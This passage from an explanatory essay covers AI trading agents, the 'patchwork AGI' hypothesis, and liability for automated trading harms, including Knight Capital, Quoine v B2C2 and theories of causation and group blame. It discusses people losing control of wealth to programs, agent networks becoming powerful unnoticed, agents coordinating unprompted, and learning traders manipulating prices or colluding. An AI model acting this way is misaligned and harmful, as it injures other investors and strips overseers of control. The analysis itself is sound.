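Getting money from people can be much faster than investing. Hu and Rong mention Terminal of Truths, an AI account on X created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a memecoin associated with it reached a market value of $1 billion in December 2024. The agent could not spend that market value, and the novelty of an AI asking for money may not last. But an agent that could repeat this fundraising would not have to wait for its investments to grow.

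People could also lose control of wealth they still legally own. Suppose ten funds let programs make all their investment decisions, and managers who overrule their program usually get lower returns than those who don't. Clients then move their money to funds whose managers don't interfere. After some years, the programs' decisions determine which companies can raise capital, and the managers' authority is mostly formal. This doesn't require any program to have its own wallet or the programs to share a goal. This outcome seems more likely than an agent that owns itself, but also easier to reverse, because the managers keep the legal right to step in.

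Language-model agents can act on the world in more ways than conventional trading programs, which can move prices but can't hire a lawyer or build a factory. Build or die gave each of its agents a virtual computer, a web browser and an email address, and an agent with those tools could spend its trading profits on almost anything sold online.

### Could a trading firm transform the world?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah and a reader argued over a stronger version of this objection in the comments on *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors* (2020), an issue of Shah's newsletter. "Transformative" AI here means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

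The reader imagined a trading company that was ahead of everyone else in AI. It could limit its losses by letting its programs control only a fraction of its money, so it could profit from them without making them safe or reliable in general. Each further investment in AI might look worthwhile, and the company might never have a commercial reason to stop before a catastrophe.

Shah couldn't see how a trading system would have an effect on that scale. It would have to become an almost all-knowing superintelligence while its own researchers believed it wasn't one, and both seemed unlikely. The reader replied that the point was about incentives, because if a trading company had the lead, it might still find it profitable to continue even if its researchers could see every danger.

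The argument about incentives is sound. A firm that gives a program $50 million and doesn't let it borrow can lose about $50 million, but the program's orders can cost other people far more, and the firm has no financial reason to count those losses. The weak point is the assumption that a trading company would be in the lead, since general capability is advancing mainly in AI laboratories.

Trading firms are investing heavily, however. The trading firm Jane Street bought $6 billion of computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. Ron Minsky, who helps run Jane Street's technology, said that much of the value comes from researchers trying very different model designs. The purchase shows that a trading firm can afford large-scale AI research, but not that its models can do anything besides trade.

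Like the hydrologist, a trading firm can also use a laboratory's model without matching the laboratory's research. Advances in general AI can therefore reach the markets quickly, although a laboratory that rents out its model can withdraw it.

### General intelligence from many narrow agents

Tomašev and colleagues question whether general AI has to come from one organisation at all. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", a network of narrower agents reaches this level before any single system does. Tomašev and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

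1. General intelligence requires many abilities, including reasoning, memory and creativity, and no single model yet has all of them.
2. Agents have different tools and supporting software, so they are good at different things.
3. Using the most powerful model for every task is too expensive. Customers will pay for cheaper specialists, and developers will build more of them.
4. Agents that can communicate can divide up a task. To write a financial report, one agent could find news and company filings, a second could extract the figures, a third could analyse them, and a coordinator could combine the results.
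5. As the network gains more agents and connections, it may become able to do everything people can do, although none of its members can.

The argument requires agents with complementary skills, ways to find each other, and common standards for exchanging messages. Deploying them also has to be cheap and easy, or the network will stay sparse. A better coordinating program could suddenly turn a loose network into a general system, but Tomašev and colleagues think agents might also manage without a coordinator by borrowing or buying each other's skills. People could do some of the work, as long as the network set the objectives and gave them only narrow tasks.

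The main danger is that no one would notice a network of agents becoming powerful. A laboratory that deliberately builds a powerful system can test it and add safeguards, but no one would necessarily test a network that became powerful as its members connected to one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across many subjects. Such a network would have a collective capability that could do great harm if someone misused it. The five steps do not show whether it would also have a goal of its own.

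Coordination would also have to be reliable. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the task succeeds about 36% of the time. If the agents can recognise a failed step and repeat it once, the success rate rises to about 95%. A patchwork therefore needs members that can check each other's work, and checking a step is sometimes as hard as doing it.

Today's trading programs meet few of these conditions. Many have similar skills, their owners keep their methods secret, and they influence each other mainly through orders and prices. Agents that sell each other services, as those in *Build or die* did on a tiny scale, are more likely to meet the conditions. In 2026, some AI agents under test coordinated with each other without being told to, so that part of the argument is no longer purely hypothetical.

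Some critics doubt that connecting weak agents could produce a strong one. One online commenter imagines fifteen house cats that trade by dropping things down a chute. Trade might leave them better off, but they would not learn abstract mathematics, partly because they could communicate so little. The Kelly market has a similar limit, since its price can settle only near a belief that one of its traders already holds.

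AI agents can exchange far more than prices. Tomašev and colleagues point out that they can communicate very quickly, and that copies of the same model may have fewer conflicting aims than people in a company do. By dividing up the work, agents can then produce results that none of them could produce alone. But dividing up the work can't supply an ability that every agent lacks. For example, if none of them can tell a correct proof from a convincing mistake, adding more of the same agents won't help.

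The objection weakens as the individual agents improve, but so does the case for worrying about the network in particular. Once the agents are good enough to form a generally intelligent system together, a single model may be almost generally intelligent by itself. The period in which only the network had general intelligence could then be quite short.

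## Who is liable today when automated trading does harm?

In the United States, the European Union and Britain, the firm that deploys a trading program is liable for what the program does. The law assumes that the program has an owner, as nearly every trading program in use today does, but a network of agents that nobody designed would have no owner to sue.

Companies have tried to avoid liability for their software. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, the airline claimed that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions. A tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay, according to Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group also cites Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, who points out that an AI system can't be an "agent" in the legal sense,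 which means someone who acts on another's behalf and owes that person duties. A program can't owe duties, so the law treats it as a tool. A trading program that learns could pass every test of agency that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed and still legally be its owner's tool.

Once a regulator knows whom to pursue, it must still establish what they did wrong. For many failures of automated trading, it doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm, because financial firms break the law if they neglect their duty to control their programs.

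### The duty to control a program

In the US, the main rule is the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. A broker must have controls that automatically block orders exceeding a customer's credit limit or the firm's capital limit, and that stop obvious errors, such as duplicate orders or absurd prices. It must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The risk checks that a broker runs on a pension fund's order are required by this rule.

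EU law puts similar duties on the trading firm itself. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm's trading systems must be resilient, have suitable limits, and not contribute to a disorderly market or serve any purpose that breaks the rules on market abuse. A technical standard known as RTS 6 turns this into procedures:

- Before the firm deploys a program or changes it substantially, staff must test it, and someone whom senior management has designated must authorise the deployment.
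- The firm must limit what a new program can do at first, for example by capping the number and value of its orders.
- Staff must monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all of the firm's open orders at once.
- The firm must run automated surveillance of its own trading for signs of manipulation.

A firm that buys its software or outsources its trading systems remains fully responsible for them.

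European rules also require trading firms to record which person or algorithm made the investment decision behind each order, and which person or algorithm decided how to carry it out. If a fund manager chooses to sell and a program splits up her order, the record contains a code for each. When several people made the decision, the firm has to name the one with primary responsibility.

With these records, an investigator can find out which program sent an order but not why. If the firm retrains the program every night and keeps the same code for it, the investigator also has to work out which night's version was running.

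Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and it also holds individual managers to account. A firm must tell the FCA what each of its senior managers is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, the FCA can act against that manager, provided it can show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who failed to take those steps can be liable even without having seen the code.

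### What regulators have found

Firms don't always carry out these duties well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of ten firms that trade with their own money, and their compliance with RTS 6 varied significantly, according to the law firm Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Some had out-of-date policies. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) notes that firms' self-assessments had improved, but *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article on the CFA Institute's blog, lists unclear accountability and insufficient testing among the remaining weaknesses.

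The FCA had already raised some of these problems after a 2018 review, when it asked firms for better documentation and more clarity about which of their trading was algorithmic, according to Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. This time it obtained attestations, which are formal assurances about compliance, from two firms, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Ten firms are too few to show how common the problems are across the industry, but one would expect these firms to know the most about controlling trading programs.

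ESMA wrote its supervisory briefing of February 2026 to advise national regulators in the EU, because their practices had diverged on matters such as testing, outsourcing and the checks firms run before sending an order. It also covers who must comply when one firm uses another's algorithm or trades through a chain of firms. The briefing isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

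MiFID II and RTS 6 do not specifically address AI, as Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* explains, so a trading system that learns must meet the same requirements as a program that someone wrote line by line. It may also count as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, but the Act's strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses. The financial uses on the list that legislators adopted in 2024 were credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not trading.

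Neither the FCA nor ESMA introduced new rules in these documents. In the United States, Better Markets complains that the SEC is withdrawing rules on the oversight of AI. American banking regulators revised their guidance on financial models in April 2026, for the first time in 15 years, and left out generative AI and AI agents. The Market Access Rule still applies to orders sent by any kind of program.

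### Knight Capital

The SEC first enforced that rule after the failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight's customers and its own traders accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its router split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) shows that the fault went back years. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched it on after that, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

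In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use a service that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still activated Power Peg. No one checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

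When the market opened on 1 August, the faulty code began sending child orders and didn't stop. Over the next 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

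Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The screen that staff used to monitor the firm's positions didn't display the limits, so they had to know them already.

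In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013). The SEC faulted Knight's controls and procedures, rather than its losses or the technician's mistake. It found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would block orders automatically, and no adequate procedures for installing code or handling an emergency. Its chief executive had certified only that it had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling.

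The SEC called these violations "willful". In American securities law, a violation is willful if the person knew what they were doing, even if they didn't know it was against a rule. Knight could therefore commit a willful violation although nobody there wanted the trades.

The case shows how little a regulator needs to prove under a duty of this kind, but also that such a duty may leave investors uncompensated. Knight's trading made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. The settlement the SEC announced included no payment to the investors who lost out.

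The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to take care. But when a faulty program harms other traders and makes a profit, its owner doesn't face such a loss and has far less reason to look for the fault.

Firms can also face charges over changes their staff make to a model. According to the CFA Institute article, the investment firm Two Sigma agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges after a researcher altered live trading models without adequate oversight. As with Knight, the charges concerned the firm's controls.

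### Quoine v B2C2

When two programs make an absurd trade with each other, the dispute may reach court as a contract case. The court then has to decide what the programs' owners knew about a trade that neither of them saw. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main market maker on it. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program to match. The program lost access to prices from other exchanges and stopped generating new orders. The order book where traders bought ether with bitcoin gradually emptied.

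B2C2 was another market maker on the exchange. Its program based its prices on the 20 best orders in the order book. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, had realised that the book might be empty at some point, which would leave the program with no prices to work from. He gave it a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

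On 19 April, because the order book was thin, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's deep price. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

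Quoine's main defence was that the trades had been a mistake. A contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known, but only if it also behaved unconscionably. These tests were difficult to apply because no one at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so what it did on the night depended on what Boonen had built into it. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the deep price, and whether he had set out to profit from that. The trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program, but the appeal judges extended the period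 up to the moment of the trade. Someone who later discovered another trader's mistake, and left the program running to exploit it, could no longer rely on having written the code innocently.

Boonen had not done this. The courts accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened. He had thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he learned of Quoine's problems only afterwards. The majority also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but were not mistaken about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

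Quoine could have protected itself with a better contract. Its agreement with users said that completed trades were irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but Quoine hadn't given users enough notice of the statement for it to become part of the agreement.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the cancellation stand. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning the circumstances, and that such a trader would clearly have concluded there had been a fault. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them shouldn't commit people to trades that anyone could see resulted from a fault. He would have set the trades aside because doing so would not harm B2C2 or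 anyone else.

The majority found this approach artificial because it relies on imagining people inspecting the terms of a trade, when both sides had chosen a method that gave them no chance to do so. Traders benefit from knowing that a completed trade will stand, but Mance's approach would overturn few trades if courts reserved it for prices as extreme as 250 times the market rate.

The two approaches differ more when the trading program learns. Suppose B2C2's program had learned by trial and error that it was profitable to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever the order book was empty. No one would have chosen that price, so asking what the programmer had in mind when choosing it would not help. A court could still find against the firm under the majority's test if someone had noticed the pattern and let it continue, but the test would be harder to apply if nobody had looked. Mance's test would work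 the same way for both programs, because it depends on how the trade would look to an informed trader.

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop differently for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But determinism isn't quite the feature that matters, because a program that is no longer being trained may also give the same output for the same input every time, even though no person chose those outputs.

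### Manipulation that no one intended

Laws against market manipulation raise the same problem more acutely. In American law, spoofing, Navinder Sarao's offence, requires an intent to cancel the orders, and the broader ban on manipulating securities prices also depends on the trader's state of mind. Prosecutors can often infer intent from how a program works. Sarao's software, for example, kept large orders just out of other traders' reach, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that.

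A trading program that learns may manipulate the market even if nothing in its code tells it to. In a simulated market, Mizuta evolved a program whose only instruction was to make a profit. It pushed the price up and sold to the traders who followed. If a firm's program did this in a real market, the firm could truthfully say that no one had told it to.

In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of their paper with the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, Azzutti and Stiehl argue that rules based on intent and causation may stop working for programs that learn by themselves. Such programs can discover old and new forms of market abuse without instruction. Some are "black boxes", whose behaviour their own developers can't fully predict or explain, so a prosecutor can't find a purpose in the code or easily establish what caused the program to act as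 it did. Deep reinforcement learning, one of the most successful families of methods in research on automated trading, is also the one economists have used to test whether programs can learn to collude. When Azzutti and Stiehl wrote, though, most trading systems still combined human and machine decisions.

The problem affects only some cases. Azzutti's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), distinguishes four ways AI trading can be involved in manipulation. Someone may trick a trading program, as the researchers who altered news headlines did. A program may disrupt the market by accident. A person may deliberately use a program to manipulate prices. The fourth possibility, which is new, is that a program may learn to manipulate without anyone wanting it to. In the first and third cases, ordinary law can deal with the human culprit. Duties like the one Knight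 breached cover at least some of the accidents.

Even there, a firm would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. The exact scheme may be impossible to predict, but researchers have published several experiments in which profit-seeking programs learned to manipulate prices or collude. Better Markets reports that the Bank of England also warned in 2025 that trading programs might learn to make market stress more likely because they profit from it. A court could reasonably expect a firm that trains such a program to watch for this behavior.

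Intent is also less of an obstacle in the EU than in America. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation partly by its effects, so an order that gives a misleading signal about supply, demand or price can count as manipulation. One of its examples is using algorithmic orders to start or strengthen a trend, much as Mizuta's program did. National regulators can fine a firm on this basis without proving intent. But the EU requires its members to criminalize manipulation only if it is both serious and intentional.

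Tacit collusion is harder to fit into either body of law. Competition law prohibits agreements and other coordination between competitors, but it lets each firm adapt independently to what the others do. In the earlier example of two speculators, each earned more because both bought 300 contracts instead of 400. They exchanged no messages, so there was no agreement. An order for 300 contracts also isn't misleading if the trader really wants 300, so even a manipulation ban that ignores intent would probably not cover this conduct.

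A regulator could instead try to ban profits above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues could calculate that level because they built the market themselves. No one knows that level in a live market, and a trader might earn unusually high profits simply by being better informed.

### Liability without intent

Azzutti proposes to define manipulation by the harm it does, and to strengthen criminal and administrative liability in several layers. He also recommends regulating trading AI in proportion to the risk of the methods it uses. This would break with "technology neutrality", the principle that the same rules should apply whatever technology a firm chooses. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl want regulators to intervene both before and after a firm deploys a program.

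One could reply that existing law is sufficient, since many legal duties don't depend on intent. A duty of supervision requires a firm to take reasonable care in overseeing its programs. Strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The table shows how each would apply if a firm's learning trader manipulated a price.

| What the firm did | Offence that requires intent | Duty to supervise | Strict liability |
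|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the program to manipulate | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Noticed the manipulation and let it continue | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |
| Never checked | Hard to prove | Liable | Liable |
| Checked carefully but missed it | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

A rule based on intent does the most damage in the third row. A firm that examines its program's trading might find something it would then have to stop, so it is safer not to look. A duty of supervision reverses this incentive. Under RTS 6, a firm that runs no surveillance of its own trading is breaking the rules, whatever its program has done.

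Having to prove intent also weakens deterrence. Suppose a trading program's manipulation earns a firm $1 million, regulators detect one case in five, and the fine is $10 million. The expected fine is $2 million, so the firm has good reason to prevent the manipulation. If regulators must also prove intent, and succeed in only one detected case in ten, the expected fine drops to $200,000, and the firm makes more by leaving the program alone. A fine of $100 million would bring the expected fine back to $2 million, but many trading firms couldn't pay it.

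Only the last row of the table requires strict liability. The argument for it is that the firm usually knows more than the regulator about how to make its programs safe. Say a monitoring system costs $200,000 a year and cuts the chance of doing $10 million of harm from 5% to 1%. That prevents $400,000 of expected harm, so a firm that has to pay for the harm will buy the system. Under a duty of supervision, the firm might do without it until the regulator learned of it and decided that reasonable firms should use it.

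Better Markets predicts that American courts will eventually hold companies that deploy AI agents to something close to strict liability, especially after a major disaster. The prediction may be right, but the group is also campaigning for this outcome, and a dispute over an airline refund is very different from a case about share prices.

Strict liability has drawbacks too. A market maker that might have to pay for harm it could not have prevented would protect itself by trading less or by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, and other investors would pay for that. Strict liability also wouldn't work well against a firm with little money. Knight's own losses left it with serious capital problems, so it could hardly have paid for a much larger loss to others.

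Removing intent from the definition of manipulation also makes it harder to tell manipulators from ordinary investors, because intent is often what distinguishes them. Someone who buys 10,000 shares to keep and someone who buys as many to start a trend may place identical orders, and both push the price up. If the law held every trader liable for moving the price, hardly anyone could place a large order. Azzutti's harm-based definition would therefore have to distinguish the two by what happens around the trade, such as whether the buyer soon sells to the people who followed and the price then falls back. But an honest investor who changed her mind the next day might produce the same pattern.

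Under any liability standard, someone has to connect the harm to a particular firm's program. This was easy with Knight, which did more than half the trading in some of the shares it disrupted. But if two programs were tacitly colluding, the order records would identify both and show only a series of moderately sized orders.

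## Can anyone be responsible for an outcome no one designed?

Knight Capital's code was faulty, and better controls would have caught it. Rules for individual firms work much less well when every firm has tested its program, every program does what its owner intended, and the harm comes from how the programs interact.

Suppose ten firms each run a program that sells 10 units of a share once its price starts to fall. The market can absorb 75 units in an afternoon. One afternoon all ten programs sell, for a total of 100 units, and the market fails. Buyers disappear, and savers with waiting sell orders get almost nothing for their shares. A supervisor who inspected the firms one by one would find each program sensible.

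### Who caused the failure?

Courts traditionally ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's wrongful act. *The Structure Model Interpretation of Wright's NESS Test* (2003) explains that this test fits common sense in simple cases but gives strange results when there were more causes than the outcome needed. Any of the ten firms can point out that without its 10 units, sales would still have been 90, enough to make the market fail. All ten would be right, so the test implies that none of them caused the failure.

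In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element in a sufficient set (NESS). According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he was building on Mackie and on Hart and Honoré, who had developed a nearly identical test. Firm A and any seven of the others together sell 80 units, which is enough to make the market fail. Without A, the seven sell only 70, which isn't enough. A is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient set. The same is true of every other firm, so all ten are causes.

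Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law*, objects to American courts' move away from the "but for" test. He warns that a related idea, the "causal set", could lead courts to find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, as is the case with firm A. But the "but for" test has the worse result here, because under it none of the sales that produced the failure counts as a cause. Calling a firm a cause also doesn't settle whether it is liable, as Weigand's warning might suggest. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation from legal responsibility and from final liability. For example, most drivers in a traffic jam have done nothing wrong, though they all help to cause it.

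The NESS test only answers yes or no. To divide responsibility, several researchers use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the ten firms sell one after another in a random order, and that whichever firm takes the total past 75 gets all the responsibility. That is always the eighth seller. Each firm is eighth in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets a 10% share. The general formula is

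φᵢ = Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

Here n is the number of firms, J is any group that leaves out firm i, and v is 1 if a group's sales are enough to make the market fail and 0 otherwise. Firm A makes a difference only when it joins exactly seven others. There are 36 such groups, each with a weight of 7! × 2! / 10!, or 1/360, so the weights again add up to 1/10.

The results of the three methods vary more when the firms differ in size. For example, one large firm might sell 30 units while seven small ones sell 10 each.

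| | Share of sales | Passes "but for"? | Passes NESS? | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 30% | Yes | Yes | 37.5% |
| Each small firm | 10% | No | Yes | About 9% |

The "but for" test picks out only the large firm. The Shapley value assigns that firm a share of responsibility larger than its share of sales, because the market could not have failed without it.

The Shapley value can also be oddly sensitive to the exact limit. If an eleventh firm had sold 6 units alongside the original ten, any eight of the eleven firms would have been enough, but no seven would. The newcomer would get the same share as firms that sold 10 units, yet if it had sold 5, it would get nothing. In practice, nobody knows the limit so precisely. If every limit between zero and total sales is equally likely, each firm's expected share equals its share of the sales, which is more sensible.

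Some of the danger may also have been unavoidable. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have stopped 80% of the time and the second 40%. They would still have crashed 12% of the time, when both failed to stop (0.2 × 0.6), so the cars are responsible for only the remaining 88 percentage points. The first car gets 64 of them and the second 24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash. Similarly, if the market had a 12% chance of failing even with all ten firms holding back, each firm would be responsible for 8.8 points instead of 10.

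*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports a common complaint that the Shapley value may assign the most blame to whoever contributes most to a shared task. A market maker that handles a third of all trading, and keeps the market liquid on most days, could get a large share of the blame on a day when the market fails. Shapley values describe who contributed to a failure, but they don't determine whether anyone deserves blame for contributing.

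### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done but no person meets the usual conditions for blame or liability. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn make such gaps unavoidable. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while in use, so neither can predict or control what it will do. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either.

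One of his examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had adjusted to the building's traffic, as it was supposed to. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that the average wait would eventually be as short as possible, but not that the lift would never make this mistake, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

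The problem of many hands is older and doesn't require machines. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were developers who excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs", people who blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

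The ten firms have the problem of many hands but not quite the problem that Matthias describes. Their programs follow fixed rules, and each firm could have predicted what its own program would do when the price fell, but not what the other nine would do. If the programs learned, both problems would arise together. Matthias says that a programmer hands over part of the control of a learning machine to its environment. In a market, much of that environment consists of other firms' programs, whose programmers have also handed over part of their control.

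Whether the ten firms had control depends on what they needed to control. Each fully controlled its own 10 units and could have sold fewer or waited, but none alone controlled whether the market failed. Two firms together could not have prevented the failure, because the other eight would still have sold 80 units. Any three could have prevented it by holding back their 30 units.

Firm A also only partly meets the knowledge condition. It knows its own program's rule and, from past crashes, that many programs may sell at once. It doesn't know how many of the other nine will sell today. Suppose it thinks each has an even chance of selling, independently of the rest. The market then has about a 2% chance of failing if A stays out and a 9% chance if A sells. If a failure would cost other people $10 million, A's sale adds about $700,000 of expected harm. A can take that harm into account without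 knowing whether the market will fail.

These answers make it hard to claim that nobody could be responsible. Thompson thought that spreading responsibility over the whole group, or passing it up to whoever is in charge, distorts the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person by what they caused and what they willed. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also consider claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility "too quick", and trace them mainly to a problem of method. In the ten-firm case, the "but for" test leaves a gap that the NESS test fills, at least for causation.

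### Answering for a risk

One reply to Matthias is that people who knowingly create a risk should answer for the result even if they couldn't predict its form. Someone who throws bricks off a roof, for example, is responsible for the injuries even without knowing whom they will hit. List also rejects the idea that unpredictability alone excuses a machine's makers or operators. Matthias concedes a little of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He doesn't think statistics about how often lifts go wrong settle who is to blame for a particular failure, though they help show whether installing one was reasonable.

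Ignorance excuses a firm less when it should have known better. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of a drunk driver who sincerely believes it is safe to drive. People still blame him because they judge him by the beliefs he should have had. After the published investigations of the Flash Crash, a firm could hardly claim it had no reason to expect trading programs to sell together.

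But judging firms by the risk they add has a perverse result when everyone expects the worst. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and all the fish die. Judged separately, each fisherman deserves almost no blame, because he reasonably believed that he could make no difference.

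The same thing happens to the ten firms. If firm A thinks each of the others is 99% likely to sell, the market is about 99.7% likely to fail without A, and A's own sale adds only 0.3 percentage points. Each firm adds less to the probability of failure as failure becomes more certain. If responsibility depends only on how much each firm raises the risk, then no firm is responsible in the cases where the danger is most obvious.

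### Blaming the group or the people who set its rules

Friedenberg and Halpern deal with this by first asking what the group could have done. In simplified form, their measure of a group's blame is

(reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

where the reduction is what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and N sets how far the cost of doing so counts as an excuse. Suppose the ten firms could have reduced the chance of failure by 80 percentage points at a cost of 20, and N is 100. The group's blame is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the Shapley value gives each firm a tenth of that. If coordinating would have cost 90, the group's blame falls to 0.08. Fishermen with no common language deserve little blame for failing to agree, but fishermen who could easily have set up a system of fines deserve a lot.

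Competing traders may be more like the fishermen without a common language. Firms normally keep their orders secret, and an agreement on how much each will sell could break competition law. But an exchange might cap each firm at 7 units, which would limit total sales to 70.

Adding the exchange to the group changes the shares. If coordination costs nothing, either the exchange alone or any three firms could have prevented the failure. When the eleven organisations are added in a random order, the exchange is the one that makes prevention possible if it comes first, second or third. It gets 3/11 of the blame, or about 27%, and each firm gets about 7%. If the law instead prevents the firms from coordinating at all, the exchange gets all the blame. That would be unfair if the exchange had no reason to expect a failure, so the formula should use the chance of harm that a reasonable exchange would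 have estimated. An exchange that had seen the same programs sell together the previous month would have little excuse for not expecting a failure.

This approach assumes that a group's blame can be divided with nothing left over. The philosopher David Cooper denied this in 1968, comparing a group's wrongdoing to a good stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no one can say how much of it comes from the carrots. In the ten-firm case, dividing the blame equally at least treats identical firms alike. It is much less clear how to divide it among a firm that sold shares, a firm that withdrew its bids and an exchange that changed its rules.

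Perhaps the group itself should be responsible. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility that isn't reducible to their members' responsibility. The best-known example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Treating the company as the wrongdoer would have filled that gap in responsibility.

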